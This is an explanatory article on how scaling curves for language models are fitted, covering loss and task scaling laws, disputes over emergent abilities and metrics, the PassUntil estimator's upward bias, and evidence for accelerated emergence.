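# Capability Gains That Accelerate with Scale: How the Curves Are Fitted and Explained

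## Scaling curves, pass rates and what counts as acceleration

A scaling curve is a graph of how well a family of machine-learning models performs as the models get larger. Researchers draw such curves for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly to forecast what a bigger model will do before paying to train it. Curves of how well a model predicts text are smooth and follow a simple formula over a wide range of sizes. Curves of task scores, in arithmetic or code writing for example, are less regular, and some stay near zero for a long stretch before climbing steeply. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that scores on some tasks climb faster than a formula derived from text prediction allows, a pattern they named "accelerated emergence". People who disagree about steep curves are often measuring different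 things, so definitions are especially important here.

### Scale and loss

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the tokens that actually follow get a higher probability. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters (N), the amount of training text, or the training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the hardware carries out.

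Parameters, training data and compute usually rise together, though not always in the same proportion. Hu and colleagues trained each of their models on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters saw ten times the text. It also took a hundred times the compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that many developers instead used the same number of training examples for every model size, in which case ten times the parameters takes only ten times the compute. They also mention DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but used similar training compute. A slope is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of scale is on the horizontal axis.

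The standard measure of text prediction is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. At one quarter the loss is 1.39, and at certainty it is zero. Training loss is this average over the training text. It falls with N according to the loss scaling law, which Hu and colleagues credit to Kaplan and others (2020):

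L = cN^(−α) + L0

Researchers fit the positive constants c and α to results from models they have trained. L0 is the error that no model can remove. For example, even a larger network cannot predict with certainty whether "I would like a cup of" continues with "tea" or "coffee".

The term cN^(−α) is a power law. Subtracting L0 from both sides and taking logarithms gives log(L − L0) = log c − α log N, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. This is why people usually draw these curves on log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in N halves the removable loss, L − L0, say from 0.8 at 10 million parameters to 0.4 at 100 million, 0.2 at a billion and 0.1 at ten billion. These four points drop and then flatten out on ordinary axes, but lie on a straight line on log-log axes. The line is straight only if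 L0 is subtracted first. If L0 is 1.5, the total loss is 2.3, 1.9, 1.7 and 1.6 at the same four sizes, and these points curve even on log-log axes. A poor estimate of L0 can therefore make the line look bent when the removable loss follows a power law.

The law has a good record. According to Wei and colleagues, scaling curves for this kind of loss span more than seven orders of magnitude. In Hu and colleagues' models, which have 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, the final training loss followed the law even though the loss of two of the larger models spiked partway through training.

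### Scores on a task

A language model usually picks its tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The pass rate, P, is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Small pass rates are easy to miss. If the pass rate is one in ten thousand, a test of a hundred attempts will nearly always record no correct answers. Hu and colleagues detected pass rates of about one in a hundred thousand by drawing up to 100,000 answers to a single question.

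Pass rates also depend on what counts as correct. Under exact match, an answer is correct only if it matches the reference answer completely, so a four-digit answer with three correct digits is marked wrong. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that has learned nothing scores about 25 percent by guessing, rather than zero.

Many of the disputed tasks involve in-context learning, in which a model works out what to do from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. The curves also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the text. Two models of the same size, trained in the same way but with different seeds, can score differently. If a curve contains only one trained model per size, a reader cannot tell how much of a jump comes from scale and how much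 from the seed.

A circuit is a group of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Similarly, a car's brake pedal, fluid line and brake pads work together to slow the car, whatever its other parts are doing.

### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They inferred that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

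"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots arithmetic scores against training compute, with one point per model, and the plot is typical of the evidence. The test comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks, and consists of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, with two worked examples in the prompt. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Google's LaMDA stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3's scores then rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA's at about 10^23 FLOP (68 billion).

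The two families began improving sharply at levels of compute that differ by a factor of five, so arithmetic has no fixed threshold. Wei and colleagues made this point, and added that PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had not. The plots also put compute on a logarithmic scale and the score on a linear one, which can make proportional growth look like a sudden jump. A score proportional to compute would go from 0.1 to 1 to 10 to 100 percent as compute increased tenfold three times.

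Whether an ability counts as "not present" in small models also depends on how it is measured. For six of the BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers alongside the usual scores, and the loss was already improving among small models whose scores had not moved. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues built a broader argument about the choice of metric on this kind of observation. Wei and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the improving loss did not explain why the scores jump or allow anyone to predict where they would. They called the jump a phase transition, borrowing the term loosely from physics to mean "a dramatic change in overall behavior".

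### Sudden, accelerating, abrupt inside

People often conflate three claims about a steep curve: that the score looks sudden on a plot, that it exceeds what a stated formula predicts, and that the computation inside the model changes abruptly. None of these claims implies another.

Whether a score looks sudden is up to the eye and the axes. Whether it accelerates is a question that needs a baseline, and the baseline of Hu and colleagues is the task scaling law, P = exp(−cN^(−α)), which they derive from the loss scaling law. Taking logarithms twice turns the pass rate into F = log(−log P), which falls as P rises. Under the task scaling law, F plotted against log N is a straight line with slope −α. The local slope is how fast F falls per unit of log N at a given scale, stated as a positive number. A curve accelerates, in this sense, if its local slope grows with scale. Two invented curves show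 how little this has to do with appearances:

| Parameters | Steady curve: pass rate | Steady curve: F | Accelerating curve: pass rate | Accelerating curve: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.03% | 2.08 | 50% | −0.37 |
| 1 billion | 1.8% | 1.39 | 54% | −0.48 |
| 10 billion | 13.5% | 0.69 | 62% | −0.74 |
| 100 billion | 36.8% | 0.00 | 75% | −1.25 |

On the steady curve, F drops by 0.69 at every step, as the formula requires, even though the pass rate's rise from almost zero to more than a third looks like a breakthrough. The accelerating curve does not look sudden, but its F drops by 0.12, then 0.25, then 0.51, so its local slope roughly doubles each time.

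Real tasks divide in a similar way. Researchers usually cite Emoji Movie, in which a model names a film from a string of emoji, as an emergent task. In Hu and colleagues' experiments it stayed close to the straight line. A fit to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters predicted a pass rate of 0.24 percent for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, and the measured rate was 0.26 percent. This is evidence only about the stage before the visible jump, which a model with such a low pass rate has not yet reached. On a task called Dates, performance improved smoothly from the smallest model onwards, but F bent away from the straight line in the direction of acceleration.

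Neither kind of observation shows what happens inside the model. The task scaling law assumes that the loss on every token of the answer falls smoothly, so a score can appear to jump without any abrupt change inside the model. Acceleration does not require an abrupt change either. In the explanation that Hu and colleagues favour, several circuits each improve at their own steady rate, and the score follows whichever is currently best.

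A flat pass rate also doesn't show that a network's method has stayed the same. A pupil who stops reciting the times table from memory and learns to multiply gets the same mark on a times-table quiz, and a network could likewise replace one circuit with another without changing its pass rate. Even if a new skill raises the score on its own small task, the rise can be too small to notice in a total across many tasks. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) studies a toy problem in which individual skills emerge while the overall loss follows a power law. For natural language, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) cites earlier work on individual prediction tasks that found mostly smooth curves and some abrupt ones, and it leaves open how the abrupt ones fit with smooth scaling laws.

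There is a further trap in reading internal events off the scale at which an ability appears. Suppose an observer declares a task learned once its loss falls below some threshold ε. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) works out where that happens if the task's loss follows a power law in scale x with coefficient C, exponent α and floor L∞:

x = (C / (ε − L∞))^(1/α)

The loss changes smoothly with scale, but the ability still appears at a definite scale. That scale is very sensitive to the constants. With the exponent α at 0.3, halving the coefficient C reduces it to about a tenth. A modest difference in coefficient, exponent or floor can therefore make one ability appear at a much smaller scale than another, without any abrupt change inside the model. To test its proposed mechanism, the paper suggests measuring the model's internal geometry independently of task scores and repeating the training over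 several seeds.

### Scale and the calendar

AI progress can also accelerate over time, which is different from accelerating with scale. The best-known measurements come from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The analysts kept the highest index value reached by each date, which left 17 data points, and fitted two straight segments that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was 8 April 2024, with the index rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the faster pace is better established than its starting date. The analysts did not test the two segments against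 a smooth exponential.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and found that progress had sped up on three. For each of those three, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a flatter one for all other models. But Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, models began producing reasoning tokens, developers spent more computation on each answer, and they relied more heavily on reinforcement learning (training by reward) after the main training run. The trend therefore cannot show how much each change contributed to the acceleration.

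More to the point, the horizontal axis is the date. If S is the index and C the training compute, the yearly gain splits roughly into two parts:

dS/dt = (dS/d log C) × (d log C/dt) + m

A scaling curve measures dS/d log C, with data and methods held fixed. The factor d log C/dt is how fast developers increase their compute, and m covers everything else, including better data, better training methods and longer computation per answer. The yearly gain can double while the scaling curve stays straight if compute grows faster or m increases.

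Two models in Epoch AI's tables fit the upward trend in scores over time, but the one trained with more compute scores lower. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 125.8 on the index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter as much, and scores 139.6. The estimate for GPT-4 is rough, but even the low end of its interval is above the estimate for gpt-oss-120b.

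The index doesn't favor either reading, because its statistical framework, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), contains no information about time or compute. Getting a scaling curve from the index would require a family of models that share their data and training methods and differ only in size, rather than a succession of record holders from competing companies.

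## How a smooth power law in loss produces a sudden rise in task scores

Exact match gives credit only when every token of an answer is correct, so a model can get steadily better at each token while its score stays near zero and then climbs. Hu and colleagues used this relationship to derive the task scaling law, applying the loss scaling law to each token of the correct answer.

### From token losses to a pass rate

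Suppose the correct answer has n tokens and the model samples at random. It has to pick the right first token, then the right second token given the first, and so on to the end. The probability of producing the whole answer is the product of these probabilities:

P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

This step is exact. The tokens don't have to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier tokens into account.

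The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so p1 = exp(−L1), and likewise for the others. Multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents:

P = exp(−(L1 + L2 + … + Ln))

Now let the loss on each token i follow its own scaling law, Li = ciN^(−αi) + L0i. If every L0i is zero and every token has the same exponent α, the sum in the brackets becomes (c1 + c2 + … + cn)N^(−α). Writing c for the total of the coefficients gives the task scaling law:

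P = exp(−cN^(−α))

In terms of F, this is the line F = log c − α log N. Adding tokens to the answer raises c, which shifts the line up without changing its slope.

The derivation assumes, among other things, that the loss scaling law holds for individual tokens, although researchers have established it only for averages over a large body of text.

Setting L0i to zero assumes that there is no irreducible loss, so a large enough model would answer the question correctly every time. This assumption fails for ambiguous or mislabelled questions. If the irreducible losses add up to 0.5, the pass rate cannot exceed exp(−0.5), or about 61 percent. F then levels off at log 0.5, so its local slope shrinks as the model grows.

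**The same exponent for every token.** If the exponents differ, the local slope is their average, weighted by each token's share of the remaining loss. Suppose an answer has two tokens and, at 0.1 billion parameters, the first has a loss of 9 and an exponent of 0.6, while the second has a loss of 1 and an exponent of 0.1. The local slope is then 0.55. At 100 billion parameters, the first token's loss is nearly gone, so the second accounts for most of what is left, and the local slope has fallen to 0.21. Hu and colleagues proved that, in general, F is convex unless all the exponents are equal. Unequal exponents and irreducible loss therefore both work against acceleration.

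**One dominant correct answer.** Many questions have several acceptable answers, and a model can produce the same answer through different token sequences. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, has at least three for the string "123". The pass rate is the total probability of all correct sequences, so the probability of one reference sequence understates it. If a model splits its probability evenly between two equally good wordings, neither can exceed 50 percent, though the pass rate can approach 100. Having several correct answers can also produce acceleration. If one correct answer is more probable in small models but the probability of another improves faster with scale, the second eventually becomes more probable and F becomes steeper. Hu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring the pass rate directly, with a sampling method called PassUntil, instead of calculating it from token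 probabilities.

### A jump on a 100-question test

In an invented task where all the assumptions hold, α is 0.3 and −ln P is 10 for a model with 0.1 billion parameters. Every tenfold increase in N roughly halves −ln P. The table also shows the probability of each token if the answer has five equally difficult tokens.

| Parameters | −ln P | F | Probability of each token | Pass rate | Expected score out of 100 |
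|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 10.0 | 2.30 | 13.5% | 0.005% | 0.005 |
| 1 billion | 5.01 | 1.61 | 36.7% | 0.67% | 0.7 |
| 10 billion | 2.51 | 0.92 | 60.5% | 8.1% | 8 |
| 100 billion | 1.26 | 0.23 | 77.7% | 28% | 28 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model will almost certainly score zero, and the next has about an even chance of doing so. The two larger models score around 8 and 28. A plot of these scores would show two flat points followed by a jump, although F is a straight line and nothing special happens between 1 and 10 billion parameters. The largest relative improvement comes before the visible rise, with the pass rate growing about 150-fold over the first step and only 3.5-fold over the last.

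The formula produces the S-shape. For any values of c and α, the curve of P against log N is steepest where −ln P equals 1, which is a pass rate of 37 percent. In this example, the model reaches that point at about 215 billion parameters, where its score is rising at a rate of about 25 percentage points per tenfold increase in size.

### Changing the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used a simpler version of the same arithmetic to challenge published claims of emergence. They assumed that each token is right with the same probability p, independently of the others, so a model gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L, which shrinks geometrically as the answer gets longer. They acknowledged that the independence assumption is false, but used it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

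They proposed using token edit distance, a metric that gives partial credit. It is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Under the same assumptions, it is about L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to the error on each token. In the five-token example above, the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 4.3 to 3.2, 2.0 and 1.1, or roughly one token for each tenfold increase in size.

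To test this on real models, Schaeffer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement became gradual, so only the metric could explain the difference. But the family had just four models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which is too few to show that the curve is smooth between them.

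In a second experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues kept exact match as the metric but generated more arithmetic problems, so that the test could detect lower pass rates. Every model in the family then scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell approximately geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts. This is better evidence about the original claims than the change of metric, because it shows that the small models had some ability even on the metric where they had seemed to have none.

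Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results for other model families. Only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics appeared in a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. Two metrics accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point if the correct option is the most probable. This suggests that the metrics may produce the jumps, but a metric used for most tasks would account for most of the jumps anyway, so the percentage needs to be compared with how often each metric is used. Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some would show a jump by chance. They estimated about a million combinations, though their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

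Google's LaMDA allowed a more direct check, since BIG-Bench includes its outputs. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the actual outcome. The multiple-choice grade jumps because it changes from 0 to 1 once the correct option becomes the most probable, even by a small margin. This cause is different from a long product of token probabilities, which multiple-choice grading doesn't involve.

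They also created jumps where nobody had reported any, in networks that process images:

- Autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, made steadily smaller errors on a set of natural photographs as the networks grew. When the score was instead the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, it rose abruptly.
- Transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to classify handwritten characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the score jumped when a success required several correct classifications in a row.
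- Convolutional networks, an older design for images, showed the same pattern on handwritten digits when a success required every digit in a group to be right.

These demonstrations prove that a metric can create a jump on its own, but they don't establish how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. In the preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the final version, they called it possibly responsible for some of them. Both versions state that language models may still have emergent abilities.

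### What a smoother metric leaves unexplained

Hu and colleagues accepted the point about larger tests but rejected the change of metric. People who use a model for arithmetic or programming want to know how often it is right, and a smooth curve for some other quantity doesn't explain why that rate rises so suddenly. No one can convert a loss into a pass rate without measuring both, either. Hu and colleagues note, for example, that a loss of 1.0 does not translate directly into an accuracy of 0.2, and they found that questions with the same loss can have different pass rates. The relationship is more consistent for averages. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work on 31 language models and 12 benchmarks that found a correlation of about −0.95 between text-prediction error and benchmark scores.

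The objection applies fully to replacing exact match with edit distance. If the correct sum is 6,912, the answer 2,912 has only one wrong digit but is off by 4,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar problem on a BIG-Bench task where the model unscrambles words. Exact-match accuracy jumped with scale, but token edit distance improved at first and then levelled off. Above a certain amount of compute, edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones, and it correlated only weakly with exact match. The paper also tested a modified form of cosine similarity, another smooth score, and concluded that converting it back to accuracy would add too much noise to be useful.

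The objection is weaker against the product formula, which does connect smooth token probabilities to exact match and which Hu and colleagues use themselves. Researchers still dispute how much the formula helps before the jump. Boaz Barak, in the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares the problem to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump gets higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to near certainty in a short time. Barak agrees that measuring height removes the sudden change, but argues that for many real tasks nobody knows what the "height" is. A long piece of reasoning succeeds only if every step does, and researchers may be unable to list the steps until some model has solved the task. In that case, they could predict a future model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

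Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some abilities show thresholds even under continuous metrics. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked the difference in log-probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentence in each of many pairs during training. For most grammatical phenomena, this difference generally grew over the same interval in which accuracy rose, even though the overall training loss fell smoothly. This result is about training time and doesn't show that larger models would follow the same pattern, but it does rule out the scoring threshold as the whole cause in those cases. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a continuous score as only one of several checks on a claim of emergence. The others include separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples, and looking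 for changes inside the model that precede the jump.

### Models that always choose the likeliest token

The derivation assumes random sampling, but people often use other decoding methods. In greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most probable token. In top-k sampling, it draws only from the k most probable. Under either method, the result also depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. For example, if the correct token has a probability of 0.28, greedy decoding outputs it when every other token is below 0.28, but not when another token has 0.30.

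Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, therefore measured the rank of the correct token instead of its probability. Their metric, RBP_k, is the share of tokens in a body of text for which the correct token is among the model's top k predictions, so RBP_1 is how often greedy decoding would pick the right next token. They tested 24 models from four families on encyclopedia articles, legal documents, code and question answering. As long as k was small compared with the vocabulary, the results followed a power law in the number of parameters, S:

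−log RBP_k ∝ S^(−α)

For k = 1, R², the share of the variation that the fitted line explains, is above 0.95 for every pairing of model family and dataset in the detailed results except GPT-2 on code problems, where it is 0.895. The law breaks down when k reaches 20,000 or 30,000 in vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Almost every correct token is in a list that long, regardless of model size, and Yue and colleagues suspect that what remains is mostly noise.

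To extend this from one token to a whole answer, they counted a sequence of N tokens as a success if every correct token ranked in the top k. If the tokens are independent and equally difficult, the probability of success is RBP_k to the power N, and its negative logarithm is proportional to N × S^(−α). This has the same form as the task scaling law and gives the same S-shaped curve. With greedy decoding, raising RBP_1 from 50 to 90 percent raises the chance of ten correct tokens in a row from 0.1 to 35 percent. The measured curves for sequences of different lengths stayed close to the fitted ones.

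The argument works better for greedy decoding than for top-k sampling. Greedy decoding always produces the correct token if it ranks first, but top-k sampling may pick another token even when the correct one is among the top k. For top-k sampling, the formula therefore overstates the probability that the model produces the correct token. The law also lacks a term for irreducible error. Taken literally, it implies that a large enough model would always rank the actual next word first, which is impossible where "tea" and "coffee" are both reasonable continuations. It is safer to read the law as a description of the model sizes that Yue and colleagues tested.

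Their exponents also show how much the suddenness of a rise depends on α. For the Pythia models on Wikipedia text, the exponent is 0.079 at k = 1, close to the 0.087 for ordinary loss, and it reaches 0.196 at k = 100. With an exponent of 0.08 instead of 0.3, the 100-billion-parameter model in the worked example would have a pass rate of 0.3 percent instead of 28 percent. A product of many token probabilities rises steeply only if those probabilities improve fast enough, and their rate of improvement on average text may be a poor predictor of their rate on a particular task.

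### Fitting scores directly from compute

If smooth token losses lie behind task scores, it should be possible to fit the scores without going through loss at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried this at Apple with the following formula, where Q is accuracy on a benchmark and C is training compute:

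−log Q = A / C^α

This is the task scaling law with compute in place of parameters. Krajewski and colleagues trained the models for this fit on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count. An exponent of 0.3 in parameters therefore corresponds to 0.15 in compute. They chose the formula because it fitted, and they don't explain the mechanism. Scores on some of their benchmarks curved upwards before levelling off, whereas an ordinary power law for accuracy would flatten from the start.

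Krajewski and colleagues corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing with Q′ = (Q − Qrandom) / (1 − Qrandom), which turns a raw score of 40 percent on a four-option test into 20 percent. They estimated Qrandom, the guessing score, by averaging the results of ten very small models. They then fitted their scaling formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Over twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

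Krajewski and colleagues compared this direct formula with the more common two-stage method, which predicts the loss on the correct answers from compute and then accuracy from that loss. The two-stage versions often fit the training data better but predicted worse, with average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points against 1.5 for the direct formula. The researchers attribute this to errors in the first stage that the second stage amplifies. Loss can therefore be a poor intermediate step for forecasting scores, even if it explains them.

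Their results are less informative about the start of a sudden rise. When fitting the formula, they left out every model that scored less than five percentage points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. In the worked example, this would remove the models with 0.1 and 1 billion parameters and leave the two whose scores had visibly risen. They also found that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance.

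Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula that allows the slope to change at one point. Its average error was slightly higher than the straight line's, at 2.5 points, but it gave the better prediction on six of the twelve benchmarks, so a single straight line may not always be enough.

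## The finding of accelerated emergence and how well the data support it

The main evidence that scaling curves can bend towards faster improvement comes from Hu and colleagues, who found such bends on five of eight small tests of in-context learning, in models with at most 2.4 billion parameters. Some of these models succeeded so rarely that an ordinary test would have recorded no successes, so the finding depends on how accurately the researchers measured very low pass rates.

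### Sampling until an answer passes

Their method, PassUntil, handles one question at a time:

1. Draw an answer at random and check whether it is correct.
2. Keep drawing until r answers have passed. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2.
3. Record K, the number of answers drawn, and estimate the pass rate as r/K.
4. Give up at a cap, which was 10,000 draws on HumanEval (OpenAI's set of 164 programming problems) and 100,000 on the other tasks.

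If r is 1 and the fiftieth answer is the first correct one, the estimate is 2 percent. The score for a task is the average over its questions.

Stopping early saves computation on easy questions. A model with a pass rate of 50 percent needs two draws on average to get one correct answer, while a model with a pass rate of one in 100,000 needs 100,000. The "infinite resolution" in the paper's title is possible only without a cap. With the cap, a model at the lower pass rate has a 37 percent chance of getting no correct answer, and the question then counts as zero.

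*Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the first preprint of the same paper, reports a trial on four public models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters. None of the models named any of 41 films from their emoji with one draw per question, but with 10,000 draws each model named between 31 and 39 of them at least once. On Date Understanding, a BIG-Bench test of reasoning about the calendar, the models answered at most two of 50 questions correctly with one draw, and between 37 and 46 at least once with 10,000.

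Thousands of draws also include some lucky guesses. The titles of films such as *It*, *Big* and *Ted* are common words, and small models produced them about as often as large ones did. Hu and colleagues removed nine films of this kind, along with three date questions that a model could answer by copying from the question. Multiple-choice tests are also unsuitable, because a model can pick the right option by luck.

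### The estimate is biased upwards

In the preprint, Hu and colleagues called r/K an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true pass rate, but it is biased. For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, then estimates the probability of heads as one divided by the number of tosses. Half the time the estimate is 1, a quarter of the time it is 1/2, an eighth of the time it is 1/3, and so on. The average is about 0.69, although the true probability is 0.5.

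The preprint's proof correctly shows that the average of K is r/p, where p is the true pass rate. But the average of r/K is larger than r divided by the average of K, so r/K overestimates p on average. In the final version, Hu and colleagues instead call r/K the maximum likelihood estimate, the pass rate under which the observed K is most probable. This is true, but maximum likelihood estimates can be biased, as r/K is here.

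For r = 1, the probability that the first correct answer comes on draw k is p(1 − p)^(k−1). Without a cap, the expected estimate is therefore:

E[1/K] = Σ p(1 − p)^(k−1) / k = −p ln p / (1 − p)

At a pass rate of one in 100,000, the average estimate is about 11.5 times too high, and the cap of 100,000 draws only lowers the factor to 11.3. Most estimates are much closer, with a median of about 1.4 times the true value, but rare early successes raise the average. Suppose a test has 20 questions, each with a true pass rate of one in 100,000. The model has an 18 percent chance of answering at least one correctly within the first thousand draws, and that question alone would make the score for the whole test at least five times too high.

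With r = 2, the expected estimate is about twice the true value when the pass rate is small. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead would remove the bias, but it requires r ≥ 2.

For the question of acceleration, what matters is whether the bias bends F. The table compares true values with the expected estimates for r = 1:

| True pass rate | Expected estimate | Overestimated by a factor of | True F | F from the expected estimate |
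|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.012% | 11.5 | 2.44 | 2.20 |
| 0.01% | 0.092% | 9.2 | 2.22 | 1.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 6.9 | 1.93 | 1.60 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 4.7 | 1.53 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 25.6% | 2.6 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 69.3% | 1.4 | −0.37 | −1.00 |

Up to a pass rate of 10 percent, the estimated F falls 17 to 19 percent faster than the true F, so a straight line becomes steeper but stays nearly straight. From 10 to 50 percent, the extra steepness drops to 9 percent, which bends the line slightly toward a slowdown. With r = 2, the extra steepness grows from about 7 percent at the lowest pass rates to 13 percent at a pass rate of 10 percent, which creates a faint false acceleration. Both effects are far too small to double a local slope. These figures assume that all questions are equally hard, and mixing easy and hard questions has other effects.

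The bias may not affect all of the results. For two HumanEval questions, Hu and colleagues seem to have drawn a fixed 1,600 answers per question and calculated the fraction that were correct, which gives an unbiased estimate. The pass rates they list for these questions are all whole multiples of 1/1,600, and one of them is 0.796875, or 1,275 out of 1,600. The formula r/K cannot produce that value when r is 1 or 2, because its highest possible value below 1 is then 2/3.

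### Seven models and the predictions for the largest

Hu and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, labeled 0.03, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.4 billion parameters. The models have roughly the same proportions, and their depth increases from 12 layers to 36. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the training text grew from 0.72 billion tokens to 49 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, parameters and text each increase 68-fold and compute about 4,600-fold. The number of training steps also quadruples and the batch size grows 17-fold, so a curve across these models does not isolate the effect of parameter count.

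They trained one series of models on code alone and another on a mixture of code and general text. For each series, they fitted the task scaling law to the six smaller models in two ways and used each fit to predict the pass rate of the largest. For the dataset-level fit, they averaged the pass rates over all questions and fitted one straight line to F. For the question-level fit, they fitted a separate curve to each question and then averaged the predictions.

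The question-level fit has a problem with hard questions because small models often never answer them correctly. For these questions, Hu and colleagues used the loss on a reference answer. They measured how loss relates to pass rate on the easier questions, extrapolated each hard question's loss to the 2.4B model, and converted that loss into a pass rate.

| Task and training data | Measured, 2.4B model | Dataset-level prediction | Error | Question-level prediction | Error |
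|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | +9% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% | +21% | 4.402% | +3% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9% | 0.352% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.2608% | 0.2381% | −9% | 0.3112% | +19% |

The abstract highlights the error of 0.05 percent, which is the smallest of the eight and too small for the measurement to verify. If Hu and colleagues drew 1,600 answers for every HumanEval question, the measured 5.99 percent has a standard error of up to 0.046 percentage points, about 15 times the gap between prediction and measurement, so part of the agreement is luck. An error of between 2 and 20 percent summarizes the method more fairly. The question-level fit made the prediction for Emoji Movie worse.

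The extrapolation is also short. The 2.4B model has only 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest model and was trained with 2.5 times the compute. Between these two models, the fitted pass rate on the code-only HumanEval curve rises from about 4.4 to 6.5 percent. Predicting this rise from six smaller models is useful, but many gently curved formulas would give a similar prediction.

The fitted exponents are better evidence for the baseline. On HumanEval, α is 0.29 for the code-only series and 0.30 for the mixture. The training loss of the two series falls with compute, with exponents of 0.15 and 0.17. Compute grows with the square of the parameter count in these models, so the equivalent exponents in parameters are 0.30 and 0.34. The pass rate on programming problems therefore improves about as fast as the derivation from loss predicts. Date Understanding and Emoji Movie have exponents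 of 0.13 and 0.17, so not every task follows the average loss this closely.

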